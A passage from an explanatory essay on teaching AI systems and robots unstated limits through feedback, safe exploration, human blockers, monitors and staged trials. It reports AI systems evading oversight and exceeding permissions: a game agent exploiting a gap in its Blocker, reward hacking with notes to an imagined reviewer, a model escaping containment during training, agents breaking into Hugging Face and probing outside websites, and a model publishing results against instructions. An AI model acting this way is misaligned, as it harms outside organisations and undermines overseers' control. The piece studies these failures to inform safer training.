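Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the customer's request and reaction. When the customers had realistic manners, one version of this model mistook customers who politely gave up for satisfied ones. It gave full marks to an attempt in which a shopper received nothing, thanked the program warmly for trying, and left. Three of the five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 points on the first day, after learning from one to three such attempts.

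A stricter reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It misclassified only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, but only 9 to 22 on day 60. Those runs produced only about two lessons a day, though few were wrong. Kongsilp does not know why the scores fell.

Reading reactions correctly did not help when the customers were mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see the database that the agent was changing. One asked the agent to cancel all their flights, thanked it and said that was all they needed, though the agent had not completed the task. Only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. The share of test tasks that the larger of the two models completed fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

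Even when perfect judgement limited its training to true successes, that model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its training examples came from airline requests, which were the easiest for it. It improved slightly on those and got much worse at telephone support, which it never practised.

Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The correlation was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 points or less.

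These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and every user was simulated. In the shop, nearly all of what a model learned or lost was the habit of completing a purchase, which is far simpler than common sense. Kleine Buening and colleagues got a better result with a larger model, which learned three compatible preferences over 1,500 simulated exchanges without losing the earlier ones. But that test was much shorter, and its simulated users reacted to style, which they could see directly in the model's replies.

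Like the airline customer, the tidying robot's owner sometimes can't tell at first that something went wrong. They thank the robot for a clear floor, then discover in April that the tax form is gone. Kongsilp suggests trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and also learning from later events such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking.

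## Estimating how much harm trial and error would cost

When a robot learns from objections, its mistakes hurt people before it learns to avoid them. Before allowing trials, a developer should therefore estimate how often the robot will cause serious harm, how many examples it will need before it stops, how many of the harms people will report, and how badly each one will affect the person harmed. Rough figures are usually enough to show whether trial and error is a sensible way to teach a particular limit.

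### Counting the harms in advance

Suppose the tidying robot destroys something irreplaceable once in every 10,000 sheets of paper it handles. The chance of seeing this at least once in n sheets is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 sheets. In a messy home with 50 loose sheets a day, handling that many takes 600 days. If the training method needs twenty examples, the robot has to handle about 200,000 sheets on average, which takes 11 years and destroys twenty of the family's irreplaceable things.

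A company with a bigger fleet would collect the twenty examples sooner, in four days with 1,000 robots, but its robots would still destroy twenty things. Unreported losses raise the total. If owners report 1% of their losses, the company receives one report per million sheets, and its robots destroy 2,000 things before it has twenty reports.

The lesson may still be worth the harm. Suppose it reduces the mistake to once in 100,000 sheets, and the fleet then handles 100 million sheets. The robots would destroy about 1,000 things instead of 10,000, so even 2,000 losses during training would be worthwhile. The same reasoning is much harder to defend when the harm is a burned child, and it makes no sense if the robot could have learned the same thing from a sentence of instruction.

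A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the robot handles n sheets without harm, the upper limit on its rate of harm at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. After 10,000 sheets without harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. A robot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of handling 10,000 sheets without harm.

The developer should also multiply the upper bound on the loss rate by the planned use. A record of 30,000 sheets without a loss puts that bound at 1 in 10,000. In a million homes with 50 sheets a day each, that would allow up to 5,000 losses a day.

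This arithmetic assumes that every trial carries the same risk. That isn't true in online learning, because each update changes the policy, and earlier trials are evidence about the old one. Strictly, the developer has to start counting again after every update or give some other reason to believe that the update did no damage. This is a practical concern, since some models in Kongsilp's simulations collapsed on the first day.

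### Miles and deaths

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with deaths instead of drawings. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. They used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

Since no fleet can count on zero deaths, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for imperfect cars. To convert distances into driving times, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

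| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | None, by assumption |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years | About 96 |
| The death rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 500 years | About 99 |

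At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without human control. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the death rate before cars went on sale.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or 0.01 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 0.21 such crashes per million miles, which would be about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes per mile with any reported injury than human drivers did.

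The record shows a large difference in serious crashes, but it is weak evidence about deaths alone, because Waymo's comparison combines them with serious injuries. At the 2013 human rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, too few for a precise comparison whatever the actual number. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although the methods have passed peer review and outsiders can rerun it from public crash reports. Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

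Waymo uses this record to check its software after release and uses separate methods to decide whether a new version is ready. It has little choice, because a system that learned only from its own serious crashes would have had about three examples in 271 million miles.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

A robot could reduce the risk of each trial by avoiding anything it can't undo. Most mathematical guarantees about exploration don't account for irreversible actions because they assume ergodicity, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical machines would break before they had explored much. A robot helicopter, for example, can't get back in the air by itself after a crash.

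A different proposed standard counts a robot's exploration as safe if the robot, when recalled at an unpredictable moment, can get home with at least a chosen probability, δ. The robot calculates this probability by averaging over its beliefs about how the world works. If it has no beliefs about an unvisited place, it can't calculate its chance of getting back, because the place might be a trap. It therefore needs some prior knowledge of which moves it can reverse, and a way to learn about places before it enters them.

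A robot can come to harm even when it is certain that a way back exists. If it knows that one of two corridors leads home and the other ends in a pit, but not which is which, it has an even chance of choosing the wrong one.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that finding out whether any safe way of exploring exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Their proof turns a famously difficult logic puzzle into a map for a robot to explore. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Each passage on the map is open only if a particular statement is true, and the robot can get home only if all the conditions hold. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the robot has a chance of returning could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

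The practical method checks a stricter condition that is easier to calculate. It plans with an average of the possible worlds and subtracts a penalty wherever the robot is unsure what a move will do. This guarantees the chosen level of safety if the robot's beliefs are sound, but it sometimes rules out moves that are safe enough. In one small test, a move had an 80% chance of leaving a way back, and the method overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

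They also simulated a rover on a real stretch of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, where it could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Its prior knowledge came from satellite measurements of the terrain. An ordinary exploration program soon got stuck in a crater. With a required 98% chance of return, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as the ordinary program did. With a requirement of only 70%, it learned almost five times as much again. Some safety therefore helped the rover learn, but a stricter requirement reduced how much it learned. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later method that needs less computation. It starts from a set of places already known to be safe and works outward.

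### The danger of trying everything

A developer might want a stronger guarantee that the robot will eventually act as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This property is called asymptotic optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with this property will, with probability 1, either get itself destroyed or lose the ability to get itself destroyed.

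The proof assumes that the agent never reaches "heaven", a situation in which it can collect almost the highest possible reward forever.

1. Suppose the robot has driven down the stairs nine times, gained nothing, and given up for good.
2. Imagine a second world that has been identical so far, but where the tenth trip brings the highest possible reward forever. Nothing the robot has seen can rule this world out.
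3. In the second world, a robot that never makes the tenth trip falls short forever. The promise covers both worlds, so the robot has to make the trip. The same reasoning applies to the eleventh trip, and to anything else it could try in a situation that keeps recurring.
4. If each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it survives 100 trips with a probability of 37% and 500 trips with a probability below 1%. As the trips continue, its chance of survival approaches zero.

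The robot can avoid destruction only if destroying itself stops being possible. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, since a capable machine in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. The theorem also covers any other event an agent could cause, such as the robot harming the family.

The theorem doesn't predict that real learning systems will destroy themselves, because no product comes with a promise that it will eventually behave optimally in every possible world, and "eventually" could be longer than any robot's working life. It does give developers a reason not to demand such behaviour. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and accepted that he might be missing out. An agent with prior beliefs can likewise stop exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the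 risk.

### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, an idealised agent called Mentee, never explores on its own. It hands decisions to a mentor instead, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over less and less often. The mentor must be trusted not to cause a disaster but doesn't have to be an expert at the task. Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without being able to recognise it as dangerous. For example, a parent who has never mixed two particular cleaning products may not know to stop a robot that is about to. A robot that relies on the parent to intervene could then cause harm that a robot copying the parent would avoid.

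How well such an agent performs depends on how its guarantee counts errors. Many results in online learning guarantee only that the average error per round will fall toward zero. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1/2 in the second round, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The average risk falls toward zero, but the chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 rounds is only 1 in 1,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use a stricter measure. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get the chance of avoiding it altogether, then compare the agent's result with the mentor's. They want both this gap and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero over time.

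Their central assumption is called local generalisation. If the mentor's action in one situation is safe, it should be nearly as safe in a similar situation. In symbols,

|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and two sheets of paper are 0.01 apart, handling one as the mentor handled the other changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.005.

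The assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. Intuitively, the mentor's choices may follow a pattern so complicated that answers about some situations don't show what to do in too many others. The agent then has to guess, and the small risks from many guesses add up.

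The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a family of policies simple enough to learn. One version requires a limit on how many mistakes a good learner can be forced to make, even in the worst possible series of situations. Another allows a wider range of policies but requires situations to arise somewhat randomly. Under either condition, the agent can learn the pattern from the mentor's answers and use similarity to decide when an old answer is safe to reuse. It then asks fewer and fewer questions while avoiding catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor, so its safety depends on how careful the mentor is.

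### Where real systems depart from the theorems

Several of these assumptions fail for a household robot. Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who answers immediately, before the agent acts, and always follows the same policy. A parent may be asleep when the robot finds the tax form, the other parent may give a different answer, and both may later change their minds. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover explored terrain that stayed the same, but people in a home move furniture and lock doors, so a route that was open in the morning may be closed by evening.

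Both results also depend on a description of the world that includes everything people care about. The tidying robot can always return to its dock after shredding a drawing, so a test based only on its position would classify the shredding as safe. But if the description includes every crease in every sheet of paper, almost nothing the robot does is reversible. Somebody has to decide which changes matter, which is what the robot was supposed to learn. Similarity raises the same problem, because two copies of a tax form may look almost identical to a camera when only one is signed, and adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning.

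A pretrained language model could supply some of what is missing, much as satellite measurements did for the rover. Its training text includes the facts that shredding can't be undone and that signatures matter. But the information it learned may be wrong, and a mathematical proof that starts from that information is only as reliable as the information itself. The help guarantee also applies to the long run, so it doesn't limit the harm in a family's first month with the robot.

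### Forgetting a disaster that no longer happens

A robot that has learned to stop shredding drawings may start again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated this forgetting in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. An agent using such a network usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them. The forgetting happens in four steps.

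1. The agent has many disasters early on, and the network learns to give the actions that led to them low estimates.
2. The agent stops choosing those actions, so its new experiences contain no disasters and the old examples drop out of memory.
3. Training continues on safe experiences. This also changes the network's estimates for dangerous situations, and no examples remain to correct them.
4. The estimates drift upward until the agent tries a dangerous action again.

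A bigger penalty doesn't stop the system from forgetting a disaster, because the penalty is deleted from memory along with the example. Keeping every experience helps little if disasters are rare. If a million experiences include twenty disasters, and each training step uses 32 experiences chosen at random, only about one step in 1,560 would include a disaster.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a disaster will follow within a few moves. After each disaster, the program stores the moments just before it in a permanent danger memory. It stores earlier moments, and those from uneventful stretches, in a safe memory. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so it keeps seeing dangerous moments however rare they become. The main network then trains toward

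reward + highest estimated future reward − λ × F,

where λ sets the strength of the fear. They compared agents with and without the fear model in five simulated environments.

| Environment | What counted as a disaster | Result with the fear model |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off a hill | Stopped falling within 14 rounds, while the ordinary agent kept falling from time to time |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping a balanced pole or leaving the screen | Far better than the ordinary agent, which kept failing at a constant rate |
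| Seaquest | Losing a life | Higher score, but about as many lives lost |
| Asteroids | Losing a life | Higher score and fewer lives lost |
| Freeway | A car hitting the player's chicken | Learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent never scored |

The mechanism is clearest in Adventure Seeker, where the player earns more reward the higher it stands, up to the edge where it falls. The ordinary agent quickly learned to stay back from the edge, but with further training it began to move toward the edge wherever it stood. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a robot barber that earns praise for closer and closer shaves until it cuts the customer.

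They also tried showing the ordinary network its disasters more often, but this did not help. The agent apparently needed a warning in time to change course. In Cart-Pole, a fear model that gave significant warnings only five moves ahead sometimes gave them too late, so they extended the range to 20. They suspect that the Seaquest agent accepted more danger in exchange for points, as the tidying robot does when objections carry too little weight.

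The fear model learns from disasters, so it can prevent repeats but not the first ones. Somebody must also recognise each disaster, which is easy when a player loses a life in a game but harder when a tax form disappears. The networks in these experiments were small and began with no knowledge. A pretrained language model might forget less, because it has also learned from its training text that shredding destroys paper, but these experiments can't show whether it would. Kongsilp's results on telephone support suggest that language models can forget too.

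*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the work on artificial fear, drawing on psychological research into how people's fears form and fade. Another partial remedy for forgetting is to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues did when training on rejected answers. This slows forgetting if the earlier version had already learned the lesson, but otherwise it pulls the robot back toward the old mistake. A more direct remedy for the tidying robot would be to store the moments before each loss and include them in every later round of training, even years after it last shredded a drawing.

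## Running real-world trials with limits on the damage

A memory of past disasters can't prevent the first one, so a developer also needs to limit the damage a first mistake can do. It is sensible to start trials where mistakes do no harm, and to bring the system closer to real people and property only as evidence of safe behaviour builds up. Every safeguard takes time, costs money or makes the system less useful, and none protects against every kind of harm.

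### Recordings, simulations and locked doors

The tidying robot could start by learning from recordings of people sorting paper, which puts no drawings at risk. But Saunders, Sastry and colleagues warned in *Trial without Error* (2017) that any departure from what the person did can lead to unsafe actions, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce dangerous behaviour that the imitation had avoided. Recordings of careful people also contain few near-disasters, so a robot learns little from them about how to recover from one.

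In a simulation, the robot can shred ten thousand drawings without doing any real damage. However, a simulated family objects only to what its programmers thought of, so it misses the unwritten limits. Saunders and colleagues considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Language models can now play the family, as they played Kongsilp's customers, but the simulated family may then repeat the models' mistakes about what people accept.

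Training software agents involves a similar trade-off. *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its leading models without internet access, on a large stored copy of web content. Its competitor Anthropic objects that complex web research is hard to imitate faithfully offline, and that isolating the training computers is difficult and expensive.

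In a real home, the developer can restrict what the robot can touch. The family might unplug the shredder, close the study door and give the robot a tray instead of a bin. These limits work even if the robot has learned nothing yet. But a robot that never enters the study gets no feedback about the papers there. Somebody also has to set up the limits correctly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's tests of its models' hacking skills had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

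### A person who blocks disasters

When the robot handles real papers, a person can watch it and stop it before it does something terrible. Saunders and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this idea. They wanted a program to learn a task without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. They defined a catastrophe as an action the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a program learning to drive may go slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

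The experiment had three phases and used three Atari video games. Dying in a game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. A program without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

1. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the program chose a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe action to the game instead, and the program received a penalty.
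2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block some safe actions rather than let a catastrophe through.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
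| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

The programs still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. Saunders and colleagues compared them with programs that received a penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most a program could earn in a game. The penalized programs came to cause far fewer catastrophes but never stopped causing them entirely.

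In Pong, the cause was the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. A program that had mastered the game with the Blocker in place still attempted a catastrophe about once in every 80 games. Its probability of choosing the forbidden move kept drifting between as little as one in a billion and as much as three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the program always take its most probable action. A robot therefore needs a Blocker for as long as it keeps learning.

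The first version of the Blocker failed in the game Road Runner. The player is a bird that runs from a coyote, and a program can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, which yields more points than the second. For a long time the Blocker prevented nearly all these deaths, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The program had found a corner at the top of the screen where it could wait for the coyote, and the Blocker apparently failed there because the screen looked too unlike its training examples.

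The program found this gap through ordinary exploration and went back because it earned extra points there. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames the overseer had labelled, then retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still 100 per million frames. A tidying robot that earns points for a clear floor could find similar gaps, such as folding a tax form so that it looks like a flyer.

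The Pong Blocker did hold up against other programs, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But a zone at the bottom of a screen is much easier to recognise than a piece of paper that matters to somebody.

### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time their method needs:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to check one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours.

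ρ was low because a beginner constantly attempts catastrophic actions. Once the program had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program that was already this careful would have taken 110 days, so safer learners take longer to supervise. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

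If the tidying robot mishandles one sheet in 10,000, an overseer would have to check 1.2 million sheets to see 120 mistakes. At 0.8 seconds each, this would take 267 hours, and few people could stay alert through 10,000 harmless sheets in a row. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the overseer only when the program gets near a danger or an unfamiliar situation, much as some agents ask a mentor for help. But the rule for calling must work for every new kind of catastrophe.

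Blocking also requires that someone can see the danger in time to prevent it. The researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that meet this condition. An owner can catch the robot's hand above the shredder. But if the robot puts a tax form in a pile of flyers on Monday and a teenager throws out the pile on Thursday, no single movement looks worth blocking.

AI companies now use automated overseers because their agents act too fast and too often for people to check. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to get out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the version used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, a problem that Road Runner exposed. OpenAI's monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical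 capabilities* (2026). OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, though an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

### Making mistakes reversible

Blockers will miss some mistakes, so the developer should ensure that as many as possible are easy to undo. The robot could put unwanted paper in a holding box instead of the recycling. At 50 sheets a day, a month's paper makes a stack about 15 centimetres high, which most families could store. But a family that doesn't notice a missing tax form until the following April would need to have kept a year's paper, a stack nearly two metres high.

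Between attempts, someone has to put the objects back unless the robot learns to do it itself. Leave No Trace, a method that Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains two policies together, one to attempt the task and one to return everything to the starting position. The reset policy also estimates whether it could still get back after the next action, and takes over early if that looks unlikely. This reduces how often a person has to step in, but the reset policy makes mistakes while it is learning.

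Recovery policies take over to get a system out of danger. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an early version by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. Recovery RL, by Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues (2020), first uses recorded accidents to estimate how likely each action is to lead to one. When the risk exceeds a chosen limit, a separate policy steers the robot to safety, which leaves the main policy to handle the task. The method needs examples of accidents before it starts, so someone has to stage them or already have them on record.

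Developers of language models can also undo changes to the model itself. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one of its models after noticing signs of reward hacking, such as notes the model wrote to a "reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the habit appeared, fixed the training tasks and resumed training. Restoring an older copy doesn't reverse effects outside the model, such as people having read a private letter that an agent published.

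### Robots that learn on real hardware

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that shows what robots can achieve through trial and error when people stay close by.

It trains robot arms on delicate jobs such as fitting computer parts and combines several of the safeguards above. A person first guides the arm through 20 to 30 successful attempts and spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure. A classifier trained on those examples then gives a positive reward only when the arm completes the task. A low-level controller limits the arm's movements so that the arm can safely try random ones.

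During training, an operator watches and takes over with a hand controller when the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo. The system learns from the operator's movements as well as its own. Luo and colleagues compared it with an imitation program that received a similar number of attempts and corrections but no reward.

| Task | Training time | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
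|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Threading a timing belt over pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so even a perfect score could mean a failure rate of up to about 3%. Without corrections, the arm inserted the memory card in only 48% of attempts and never fitted the dashboard part, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed every time on all three tasks the researchers tried. The operator took over often at first and eventually not at all, but still had to watch. On some tasks, somebody also had to reset the objects by hand.

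HIL-SERL treats a correction as an example of what to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes another method, RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a person takes over. RLIF is closer to learning from objections, and it can learn from the interruption even when the person's correction is clumsy. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second agent to decide when to step in and what to do, with a person as a backstop. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also still relies on people, using 20 successful demonstrations to start each of its five tasks and a person's corrections after that.

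The company Physical Intelligence has used trial and error on longer jobs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. They then had it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct it. A second model learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers used its predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected, much as COACH interprets ratings. They always marked human corrections as good.

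The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except folding varied laundry. For that task and making espresso, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Box assembly took two rounds of practice, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in. If every attempt had lasted ten minutes, the time limit in the tests, the two rounds would have taken 320 hours of robot time.

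One experiment comes close to teaching a robot that a particular habit is unwelcome. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted those attempts as failures. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. A family that folds ten T-shirts a week would need more than two years to provide 1,200 attempts, and this mistake was visible, with only one right way to fold the shirt. These robots are good evidence that machines can learn physical skills safely under close supervision, but much weaker evidence that they can learn limits nobody has stated, because people defined success before each task began.

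### Widening access in stages

A developer can combine these safeguards by giving the system more freedom in steps. The tidying robot might first only point to where it would put each sheet. Next it could move paper into the holding box while somebody is at home, then do so alone, and finally empty the box. The developer should decide in advance what track record the robot needs before each step. The drawback is that the family waits months for a robot that does the whole job.

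Physical Intelligence's robots learned in batches. They practised, the researchers retrained the model, and the new version practised again. Amin and colleagues chose batches for convenience and consider continuous learning a promising next step, but batches also let a developer test each version before it acts. In every round, the researchers went back to the original pretrained model and trained it on all the data collected so far, because this helped keep the model from drifting. A similar approach might have helped Kongsilp's models.

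OpenAI applied the same principle to language models in August 2026. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Anthropic restarted most of its paused training but kept some high-risk environments closed until a person could review them.

A system that behaves well at one stage may not at the next. The Road Runner program seemed fairly safe for 16 million frames before it found its corner. A larger model may find gaps that a smaller one missed. A robot that is careful while its owner watches may behave differently in an empty house.

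### Deciding when to stop

The developer also needs conditions for going back a step or stopping altogether. With the tidying robot, the developer might pause the whole fleet if even one owner loses something irreplaceable, or if owners suddenly start blocking more actions. Writing these conditions down before the trial helps, because nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a bad result.

When one of its most serious alerts goes off, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such rules still depend on people's judgement. Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It later discovered that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

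OpenAI has stopped major training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access during a training run on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a shutdown mechanism had also failed, so any condition for stopping a run needs a tested way to carry it out. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

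OpenAI restarted training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. It had first asked teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

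The company that wants to continue therefore still decides when that is safe. OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop when it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that nothing assures they will. A pause is expensive, and competitors may keep training in the meantime.

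### Trials that affected outsiders

Harm can occur while a system is learning, while developers test it, or after they put it to use. The September 20 incident belongs to the first group, because it happened during a training run. Most of the other well-documented incidents of 2026 happened in tests:

- In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills.
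- Also in July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.
- In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.
- An internal OpenAI model posted its results to a public website during a test, although its instructions told it to share them only inside the company.

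Finished models have also caused trouble. In October, an outside research company gave agents an impossible task, and the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). The company identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Whether harm occurs in training or testing affects what a developer should fix. A training run changes the model, so the developer can correct the reward or go back to a saved copy. A test normally leaves the model unchanged, so only the developers learn from any harm. Trial-and-error learning is therefore not to blame for all these incidents.

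Training can still cause harm that appears later. The model behind the Hugging Face incident came from reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI had started in May and June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other organisations' systems to get a better score. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws and says that cheating in training is not the only cause, but the experiment suggests that a system can learn a harmful habit from trials that hurt nobody.

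### Who pays for a trial

The robot arms in Luo and colleagues' experiments put the researchers' own equipment at risk. A family that buys a tidying robot can likewise accept some risk to its own papers if the seller explains it. The family can't accept that risk for a visitor whose letter falls out of a coat pocket, and a young child can't meaningfully agree to lose a drawing. If a company improves its robots by trial and error, the first families bear most of the losses while later buyers get a safer robot. The company could offer early users a discount and pay for whatever its robots break, but money can't replace some things, such as a child's drawing.

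Hugging Face probably never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* pointed out. It discovered the break-in itself, before OpenAI had told it anything. OpenAI faced delays and extra monitoring because of the incident, but it had chosen to run the test. Outsiders also can't give the model feedback directly. Hugging Face could complain to OpenAI's staff, but the complaint could affect the model only if they decided to train on it.

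A developer can reduce this unfairness by limiting early trials to people who have agreed to them, and by warning anyone else a mistake might affect. Since July, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations can now look for damage, but they had no chance to refuse the activity beforehand.

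## Checking whether the system avoids harm or only avoids complaints

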